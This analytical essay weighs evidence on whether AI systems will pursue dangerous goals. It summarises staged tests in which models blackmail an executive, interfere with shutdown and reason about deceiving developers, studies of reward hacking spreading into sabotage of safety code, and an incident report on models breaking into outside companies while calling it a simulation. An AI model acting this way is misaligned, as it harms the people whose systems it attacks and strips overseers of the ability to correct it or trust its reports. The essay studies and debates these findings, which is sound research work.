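In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The instructions set a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that the firm was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Over 100 runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The models almost never did so when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals.

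The obedience view predicts this result badly, since nobody asked for blackmail. The older view predicts it fairly well, but so does the imitation view. The emails read like the plot of a thriller, and a writer continuing the story would probably have somebody use the secret.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a test closer to Omohundro's example of a robot that won't let anyone switch it off. It gave models easy math problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) later reported interference in up to 97% of runs for some combinations of model and prompt.

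Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions hadn't made clear to the models whether finishing the problems or permitting the shutdown mattered more. When they repeated the test with instructions that put the shutdown first, the models stopped interfering. This result fits a model that is trying to follow confusing instructions, and would be odd for an agent that wanted to survive in order to finish its work.

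Palisade's later results are harder to explain as confusion. Some models interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, and did so more often when the prompt made it sound permanent. Either those models tend to act in ways that keep them running, or the prompt led them to imitate stories in which an AI fights back.

### When cheating spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to do this. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks known to be exploitable, which Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

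It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they simply asked what its goals were, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in half of its answers. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

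This supports Yudkowsky's 2006 warning that training can teach a different rule from the one the trainers intended, and his institute's warning that good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another.

The fix, however, favors the imitation view. The researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The reward stayed the same, so the line changed only what cheating meant in human terms. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei explains that a model told not to cheat, and then trained in a way that led it to cheat, came to see itself as a "bad person" and acted accordingly. The behavior of an agent that cared only about its score would not depend on such an idea.

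Models also cheat without any such preparation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked the model whether its behavior matched what the user wanted, the answer was no all ten times. So the model could describe the intended goal, but this did not stop it from cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an online summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

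### Are the tests too artificial?

Lynch and colleagues built their scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and failure, and they knew of no similar case in real use. The 96% blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human motives into the behavior, and lacked a clear theory of which results should count. The comparison is fair to some of the work on blackmail but less fair to experiments with a proper control. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models that differed only in the wording of their instructions,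 and the wording made a large difference.

Critics also say that such experiments "entrap" a model by putting it in situations where bad behavior is the logical next step. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognize only afterward. He points out that the cheating experiment used real training environments. This is mostly right, although the researchers also gave the model information about how to cheat.

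Artificiality can bias a test in the other direction too, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since something else about a run could have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour. Amodei describes a more direct experiment, in which Anthropic researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it would treat a test as real, and its behaviour got worse. METR (2026) warned in its March review of an Anthropic report that awareness of testing could weaken the evidence from good results.

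Staged tests can exaggerate the danger if the scenario obviously invites the model to misbehave, and they can understate it if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems.

### Break-ins at real companies

The most useful evidence from real systems is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems without permission. Each model was taking a hacking test in which it had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. Each model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

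In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way it looked for money to pay for something it needed. It kept writing in its reasoning that everything was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

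The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns with signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, though it kept going in most reruns. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other companies' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

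Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. It described the problem as recklessness in narrowly pursuing the task.

Part of this fits Omohundro's argument, since Mythos 5 looked for money and access for the same sort of reason as his chess robot. But on the older view, an agent will also protect itself and conceal its actions from people who might stop it. The models here had powerful skills and 10 to 34 hours of working time, but they used them only to look for the hidden text, and one of them tried to quit.

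The absence of concealment is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that treats its situation as a permitted exercise has little reason to conceal what it does. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and Anthropic's examination of its internal workings weakly suggested that it was less sure of being in a simulation than it claimed. Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, partly because it took the models' statements about a simulation at face value. It later said this was a mistake. Anthropic is also judging its own products, although it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

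Afterward, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The improvement suggests that training can reduce this kind of behavior. But a low overall rate can mislead. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, yet Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in most simulated runs of the situation that produced the worst one.

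### Steady goals or random errors?

An AI that takes over the world has to pursue one aim consistently through a very long series of steps. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this consistent way or just make a mess. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has a bias of 3, no variance, and an incoherence of 0%, and it could be pursuing the wrong goal. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half isn't pursuing any goal, and it has no bias, a variance of 9, and an incoherence of 100%.

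The tasks included science questions, software problems and questions about safety. In every case, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally or less coherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

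This counts against the older view that more capable systems should pursue goals more consistently. But the study measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the danger falls, or the reverse. If a larger model cuts bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, though it makes fewer errors of both kinds. The study's tasks are also mostly harmless. A model that made random mistakes on science questions could still consistently resist being retrained, and testing it on science questions would not reveal this.

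Agents have also become better at long tasks since then, and finishing a day of software work requires a lot of consistency. They therefore behave coherently when they succeed, even if they don't when they fail. A dangerous plan could resemble either case, depending on how the model came to pursue it. If training had taught the model the wrong goal, pursuing that goal would use the same skills as any other long task.

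### Why METR rates the risk as low

No AI has tried to take over the world, as far as anyone knows, and Barnett and colleagues treat this as important evidence. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, yet rarely or never catch it plotting to kill everyone.

How much this matters depends on whether current models could succeed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued, among other things, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere was very unlikely. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling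 out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe is very weak evidence against the older view. Suppose current models are so weak that they would have had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster by now if the older view were true, and no chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a disaster is then 0.99, which would lower someone's confidence in the older view from 50% to 49.7%.

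Fewer attempts than expected would be better evidence, because a weak agent can still try and fail. S.K., an online commenter who answered Barnett and colleagues point by point, replies that no current AI can survive without people, so one that destroyed humanity would gain nothing. That explains why a model with good judgment would wait, but it is less convincing for models whose judgment is poor enough to attack real companies by mistake. If such models had strong ambitions of their own, they would probably make some clumsy attempts to pursue them.

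### Weighing the findings together

Rough probabilities make it easier to see what the findings support. The figures below are guesses, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Finding | Older view | Obedience view | Imitation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models blackmail people in staged tests to avoid replacement | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Models resist shutdown, but clear instructions usually stop them | 30% | 30% | 40% |
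| Learning to cheat leads to sabotage, unless cheating is allowed | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Models attack real systems to finish a task, without hiding it or pursuing other goals | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Errors become more random on longer tasks | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying down each column favors the older view over the obedience view by 144 to 1, and the imitation view over the older view by about 3 to 1. Both ratios are too large, because the findings aren't independent (many of them involve the same few companies and training methods) and because it is easy to choose flattering probabilities after seeing the results. But the contrast between the two ratios would remain even with quite different guesses. Someone who expected AI to be obedient should have become much more worried, while anyone who already expected it to behave like a talented and unreliable person has no strong reason to switch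 to the older view.

The older view and the imitation view could also both be partly right. People seek money and power for many purposes, so a model that imitates people may do so too.

### Human, alien or unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence is much more favorable to them than this. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list six kinds of behavior that they say the theory of "alien drives" predicts:

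- Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and other scheming
- several models letting a person die in a staged test in order to preserve themselves
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating at coding tasks
- Grok, xAI's chatbot, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update
- chatbots driving users into delusions, psychosis and suicide

Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list looks human, because Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another. They conclude that the list is better evidence of "human drives" than of alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

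They are right that the list doesn't establish alien drives. But S.K. gives two examples that fit their account less well. In the first, one version of ChatGPT developed an obsession with spirals and urged users to spread messages about it online. Claude models have shown a similar tendency to drift into mystical talk. The second is Grok's outburst, which followed an instruction only to not avoid politically incorrect claims when they were well supported. Hardly any human employee given that instruction would announce that they were Hitler. S.K. also points out that human drives would be little comfort, since the ordinary Germans who supported the Nazis had them too.

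A supporter of the imitation view can also call nearly anything a chatbot writes "human," because people have written about almost every kind of behavior, including that of imaginary aliens and evil computers. The clearest nonhuman behavior comes from strange inputs, such as text designed to defeat a model's training. Barnett and colleagues dismiss these cases because they see no reason to think a superintelligent AI would face inputs chosen to confuse it. But an AI that searches through enormous numbers of plans may find such inputs itself, just as it may find the rare plan that a scoring function wrongly rates as excellent.

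Their more serious charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly trained them to sound friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to act nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Generosity would explain the cookies, and so would a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in the plan without specific evidence of it. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict language models or how easy it would be to make them act friendly, and then claimed the theory had been compatible with these facts all along.

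If friendly behaviour doesn't count against a theory, unfriendly behaviour can't count strongly in its favour unless the two differ in some relevant way, because nobody can consistently expect to become more confident whatever happens. Suppose someone gives the older view a 50% chance of being true, and thinks agents in a certain test would resist shutdown with 60% probability if it is true and 40% if it is false. Seeing resistance should raise their confidence in the view to 60%, and seeing none should lower it to 40%.

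Yudkowsky and Soares can point to a relevant difference between friendly conversation and misbehavior. Companies train models to be friendly, so a model will probably converse that way whatever goals it has. Misbehavior is more informative because it appears despite the training. The coworker is also a poor comparison, because we know a great deal about why people bring cookies to work, and nobody built the coworker by rewarding the appearance of generosity. But this defense covers only behavior that companies directly train. Good behavior in situations very unlike the training should still count in favor of the imitation view, at least when a model has no sign that it is being tested.

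Proponents of the older arguments did make some predictions. By 2008, Omohundro had described a robot resisting shutdown, and in 2010 Yudkowsky's institute warned of an AI that would feign benevolence. Models have since done both in experiments. But the early writers did not say how often the behaviour would occur, at what level of ability it should appear, or what result would prove them wrong. Their predictions were vague enough to be hard to refute, which is a lesser fault than making none. Barnett and colleagues also don't explain what behaviour would convince them that a model had alien goals.

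AI companies have the same problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. When a model scores well on an alignment test, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved the model or just taught it to pass.

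Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that AIs won't want what their developers trained them to want. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, who will reliably come to condemn lending money at interest if everyone around them condemns it. S.K. replies that people raised to condemn extramarital sex often have it anyway. The cheating experiment suggests that both are partly right, since training reliably produced the cheating it rewarded but also produced sabotage that nobody had rewarded and few people would have predicted.

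Barnett and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that developers can find and fix such problems. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, special training reduced how often o3 acted covertly from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained model was also more likely to mention that it might be in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

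### Amodei's middle position

Amodei rejects both the claim that trained AI can't turn on people and the claim that it inevitably will. He answers the first by pointing to years of evidence that models are unpredictable and hard to control. He accepts part of the argument for the second, that a model trained on many different tasks might learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and then apply that lesson to the real world. But he says that people mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that those who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a neat story about it turns out wrong.

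In his view, the argument wrongly assumes that an AI must pursue a single narrow goal and treat everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more complicated than that. Training on human writing gives a model many humanlike characters, or "personas", and later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to do its work, instead of letting it use any method that achieves the goal.

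The cheating experiment supports him on this point. The break-ins also support him, though less directly, because four models in similar situations behaved in noticeably different ways. If all capable agents converged on the same strategy, their differences in character should have mattered less.

Amodei still thinks the danger is real. Models develop many strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these behaviors will be focused and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude from what it has read about morality that humans deserve to die because of how they treat animals. It might decide that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or it might have a violent or paranoid personality. None of these requires the model to reason that power would help it reach some further goal.

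A rough calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose training leaves a powerful model with 200 hidden flaws. Each has a 2% chance of producing focused, persistent behavior, and such behavior has a 5% chance of being catastrophic. Each flaw then has only a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe, but if the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Amodei doesn't offer any. He calls the risk measurable but rejects the view that first principles show catastrophe to be inevitable, or even probable.

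This version depends much less on theory than the older one, but it no longer explains why very different flaws would all lead to the same dangerous behavior, as instrumental convergence was supposed to do. Without instrumental convergence, most strange personalities would cause odd, local problems, and a takeover would need a rare combination of ambition, patience and skill. Amodei partly fills this gap by arguing that AI systems could fail in the same way at the same time, because AI companies use similar methods and may build on a small number of base models. Well-behaved AIs might then be unable to keep the others in check.

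Other researchers at Anthropic think well of current models but worry seriously about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average human. He remains very worried about future systems, and some of his allies say we can learn almost nothing about them from current models.

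Amodei's essay also makes a testable prediction, that a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Mythos 5 attacked real companies later that year, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior that severe. The newer models do better, but a rate of 30% in the simulated copy of that incident is far from "almost never".

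## Could the kind of AI they expected still arrive?

It could, because the success of language models doesn't rule out a later method that needs little computing power and improves very quickly. A few researchers still expect one, so they think the early writers' claim about how AI would be built was premature rather than false. But their predicted dates are so loose that it is hard to say when they would have to admit they were wrong.

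### A simpler method nobody has found

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends most of the old scenario. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different learning method, closer to the brain's, and superintelligence to follow within two years of that method's first impressive results. By his estimate, more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence.

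Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units. He thinks they all run one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. The instructions for it have to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. In 2010, Yudkowsky's institute used much the same biology to argue that AI was mainly a software problem.

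According to Byrnes, a language model gets nearly all its ability from imitating human text, so it is useful early but stays near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go and chess by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into making it competent at all. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast based on language models, assumes it would take millions.

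Byrnes also thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train it, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips for a couple of weeks. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he expects the new method to need about a thousandth of that. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence, and monitoring the big data centers would hardly help. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed limit of eight top chips would then not be absurdly low.

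Bostrom models the speed of AI improvement as optimization power (the effort going into improving AI) divided by recalcitrance (how hard AI is to improve). People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think recalcitrance is high, but that optimization power will grow even faster than recalcitrance does. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff from low recalcitrance alone. His argument doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, a step he thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized.

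So even if Byrnes is right, only part of the old mechanism claim would come true. A small team with modest hardware would set off a fast takeoff, but its AI would be a learning system whose programmers had not written a goal into its code. Byrnes expects such an AI to be indifferent to human life unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first.

### Would it start out weak?

Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, but he listed exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. To show that a valuable answer can take a long time to find, he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had stayed unsolved for many years despite a million-dollar prize. He expected language models to help find the next method only in the way that search engines and software libraries do. AI helped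 to solve mathematical problems in 2026, which suggests that it can contribute more to research than that.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weak version of any new method would come first. Developers would combine it with language models, and it would become part of the existing trend. They would also run it on huge clusters long before anyone made it efficient enough for a gaming graphics card. Greenblatt expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence with so little computing power. He adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, but today's models took years to develop.

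Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to far beyond the best player, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same gain would take 10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much computing power.

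Byrnes answers that takeoff would be slow only if something kept the new method below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research while still letting it do impressive work, and he can't think of anything that would. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. This seems plausible, but neither of them can test it because the method doesn't exist.

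The history of technology gives Greenblatt some support. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment and, like Byrnes, expects a new method, argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that inventors didn't get to the airplane by improving carriages. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, agreed that new technologies often come from a different line of work, but said they usually start only slightly better than what they replace. Cars in 1910 were not much better than horses. Of three examples they discussed (cars, refrigerators and rockets), Kwa thought only rockets were a real jump. Ruthenis answered that his claim was about designs, and he didn't want to argue about speed.

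Scott Alexander also expects a new method to continue the old trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that AI companies will adopt one when language models stop improving, and that progress will probably resume from there at about the same rate. He estimates the date with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. His figures fit a simple formula:

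chance of a new breakthrough within *x* years = *x* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough one starts from. Alexander's list also includes the step-by-step reasoning models of 2024, which give a 25% chance within eight months.

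It is therefore quite plausible that a new method will arrive within a decade. A jump from unimpressive to superintelligent in a few weeks is much less plausible, but Greenblatt guesses that takeoff would last six months to a few years, which would still leave people little time to react.

### Ruthenis on the wrong kind of evidence

If the dangerous kind of AI hasn't arrived yet, today's models may provide very little evidence about it. Ruthenis argued this in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He wrote that the older arguments are about systems that can plan as well as people and hide their plans. People are the only known examples, and they deceive one another, seize power and fight bitter wars over small differences in values. Ruthenis thought language models were a different kind of system. If so, evidence that they don't scheme would show only that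 they aren't the kind of AI the older arguments warned about.

He thought developers could make language models a thousand times larger without any danger of a takeover, but that such models would never invent whole new fields of science. He attributed both limits to the same missing ability. He worried that researchers would one day add that ability through a small change in design and still assume the result was as safe as before.

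Greenblatt called the conclusion overstated. He agreed that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence of how more powerful systems will behave, but thought careful experiments on current models could still produce useful data. Ruthenis conceded that he might have chosen the title partly for effect, but mostly stood by it.

Ruthenis's argument has become harder to maintain since 2023, because models now deceive and blackmail people in tests. If that behavior comes from real planning, language models are starting to resemble the systems he feared, and studying them is useful after all. If it doesn't, their bad behavior is no more relevant to those systems than their good behavior. Anyone who uses his argument to dismiss friendly chatbots as evidence therefore can't also cite blackmail in support of the early writers.

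### Are language models becoming more like the old picture?

The early writers imagined an AI that learns by acting, pursues goals over long periods and helps design its successor. Language models have moved some way toward this. Developers now train them by rewarding successful attempts as well as by imitation, and the models work as agents on tasks that take hours or days.

Byrnes thinks the change in training is smaller than it looks. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he estimates that even if trial and reward took half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns. A rough calculation shows how the share could be so small. If a 10,000-word attempt at a problem ends in a pass or a fail, the result carries at most one bit of information, while imitating 10,000 words of human text might supply one bit per word. Byrnes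 also notes that models still reason in fairly readable language, even though the reward doesn't require it, and he takes this as a sign that imitation still dominates.

Commenters objected that some information matters far more than the rest. A model's goals and reasoning habits might take very little information to specify, while a fact about what a particular bakery sells is irrelevant to safety. Byrnes mostly agreed, and one of his examples shows how much a small change can do. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will practically never succeed. At 95%, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). So the amount of information is a poor guide to how far reward training has changed what a model can do or tries to do.

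### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Language models might be able to improve language models even if they never have an original idea. Ruthenis argues in *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* (2025) that most results in this kind of research are easy to check, because a test score either goes up or it doesn't. So a company can let its AI agents make many attempts and keep whatever works.

Ruthenis would bet against this happening, but he thinks it would be dangerous if it did. Nobody has a simple test for whether an AI has good values, so research on AI's abilities would speed up while research on its safety fell behind.

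Even heavy use of AI might not speed up progress. If each new gain is harder to get than the last, AI might do much of the work just to keep progress at its usual pace. Automating one part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 70% as long, a speedup of only about 1.4 times.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that many experts doubted short AGI timelines in 2025 but by early 2026 were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

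Signs of progress are clearer in mathematics. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR thought mathematical discovery had probably sped up but found this hard to measure. The same month, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

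Language models have come to resemble the early writers' AI in how they work, but much less in who builds them and how quickly one could get far ahead of everyone else. Leading models still need huge data centers, and several large companies remain close rivals. An AI with an idea for improving its successor would normally have to wait for a new training run to try it at full scale.

### What this defense costs

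Anyone can defend a failed prediction by saying that it hasn't come true yet. People who make this defense need to name a date or an observation that would count against them, or they face the charge of unfalsifiability that Barnett and colleagues brought against Yudkowsky and Soares.

Byrnes expects the new method to arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, though he says it could take longer. He admits that it is "tricky" to turn his view of language models' limits into concrete predictions. He is confident that they won't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, but if he were wrong, nobody would be alive to record it. A more usable test is his claim, in a 2025 essay, that language models will never do things like start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help.

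In March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that language models would still be just tools in the 2030s, and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the second prediction. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, that "might invalidate the rest of my predictions."

By October 2025, in *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, Ruthenis had come to think that language models could automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent, because finding proofs doesn't require new ideas. He gave about an 80% chance that language models would either fail to automate even their own improvement or end up as a disappointment. He changed his mind before the 2026 results came in, so this isn't an excuse after the fact, but it removed one of his best tests. He says models still lack "innovation", which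 he admits he can't define precisely. In the same essay he gave a firmer date, calling ten years an implausibly long wait for a better method.

These statements, together with the objections to them, suggest some tests:

| Observation | What it would count against | Basis for the test |
|---|---|---|
| A language model builds a billion-dollar-a-year company with no human help | The claim that language models lack an essential part of intelligence | Byrnes's own example |
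| By October 2035, no new method does important intellectual work that language models can't | The claim that only a few pieces are missing | Ruthenis's upper limit |
| The same is still true in mid-2050 | The claim that a brain-like method is coming | Byrnes's range, which he holds loosely |
| A new method does impressive work but is still not superintelligent more than two years later | The claim that it would bring a fast takeoff | Byrnes's upper limit |
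| AI does nearly all AI research for two years, and progress stays on its old trend | The claim that language models will set off an intelligence explosion themselves | Yudkowsky's remark that a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument |

Someone who predicts a date should lose some confidence as the years pass without the predicted AI arriving. Suppose they give a 50% chance that Byrnes's method will arrive between 2030 and 2050, with each year equally likely. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, half of that 50% is gone, and the chance that it will arrive by 2050 falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 33%. If it hasn't arrived by 2045, the chance falls to 20%. Someone who names no date can stay at 50% forever, but only because their confidence doesn't depend on anything that happens.

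## How large should the discount be?

The discount can be large for readers who can't judge the argument and must rely on its proponent. With the illustrative numbers below, their estimated chance of catastrophe falls from about 43% to 20%, or to 9% on harsher assumptions. Readers who can check the argument have much less reason to care about the proponent's forecasting record, and mainly need to check whether the argument still works.

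A wrong claim about a mechanism can lower confidence in an argument in two separate ways. The argument may have depended on the mechanism, and the mistake may show that the person who made it is a poor judge of such questions.

In this example of how the channels work, a theorist gives an AI catastrophe an 80% chance, and a reader would have said 5% without the theorist. Nobody has measured any of the inputs, so the results illustrate how the discount behaves and don't estimate the real risk.

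### Does the argument still work?

Let *s* be the probability that the theorist's argument carries over to language models, which expresses separability as a number. For now, suppose the reader fully trusts the theorist's judgment. If the argument carries over, the reader adopts the theorist's 80%. If it doesn't, the reader goes back to 5%:

estimate = 0.8*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)

The estimate is 42.5% (0.4 + 0.025) at *s* = 0.5, 72.5% at *s* = 0.9, and 12.5% at *s* = 0.1.

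Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same formula to criticize scientific reports on unlikely disasters. A report's probability of disaster applies only if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster would have a one in 1,000 chance if the argument were flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and his co-authors focused mostly on reassuring reports, such as those on the safety of particle colliders, but they noted that the same doubt lowers extremely high estimates.

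The 5% in the last term of the formula has to come from reasons the reader holds independently of the theorist. Otherwise, the reader is still relying on the argument they have just set aside.

Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by dividing it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. In an argument about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory could be Newton's laws, and the model would contain the positions and masses of the relevant bodies. Each part only has to be adequate for the purpose. Newton's laws are wrong about electrons, for instance, but good enough for many other uses.

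In the AI case, instrumental convergence is closer to a theory, and the seed AI in a basement is closer to a model. The model has failed, so *s* depends on whether the theory gives a similar answer when applied to systems companies train. A reader who is 80% sure that the theory is adequate, and 60% sure that an adequate theory would apply to trained systems, would set *s* at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

### What does the mistake reveal about the forecaster?

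Let *r* be the probability that the theorist is a reliable judge of this kind of question, and suppose the reader starts with *r* = 0.5. How far the misprediction should lower *r* depends on how often reliable judges would have made the same mistake, compared with unreliable ones.

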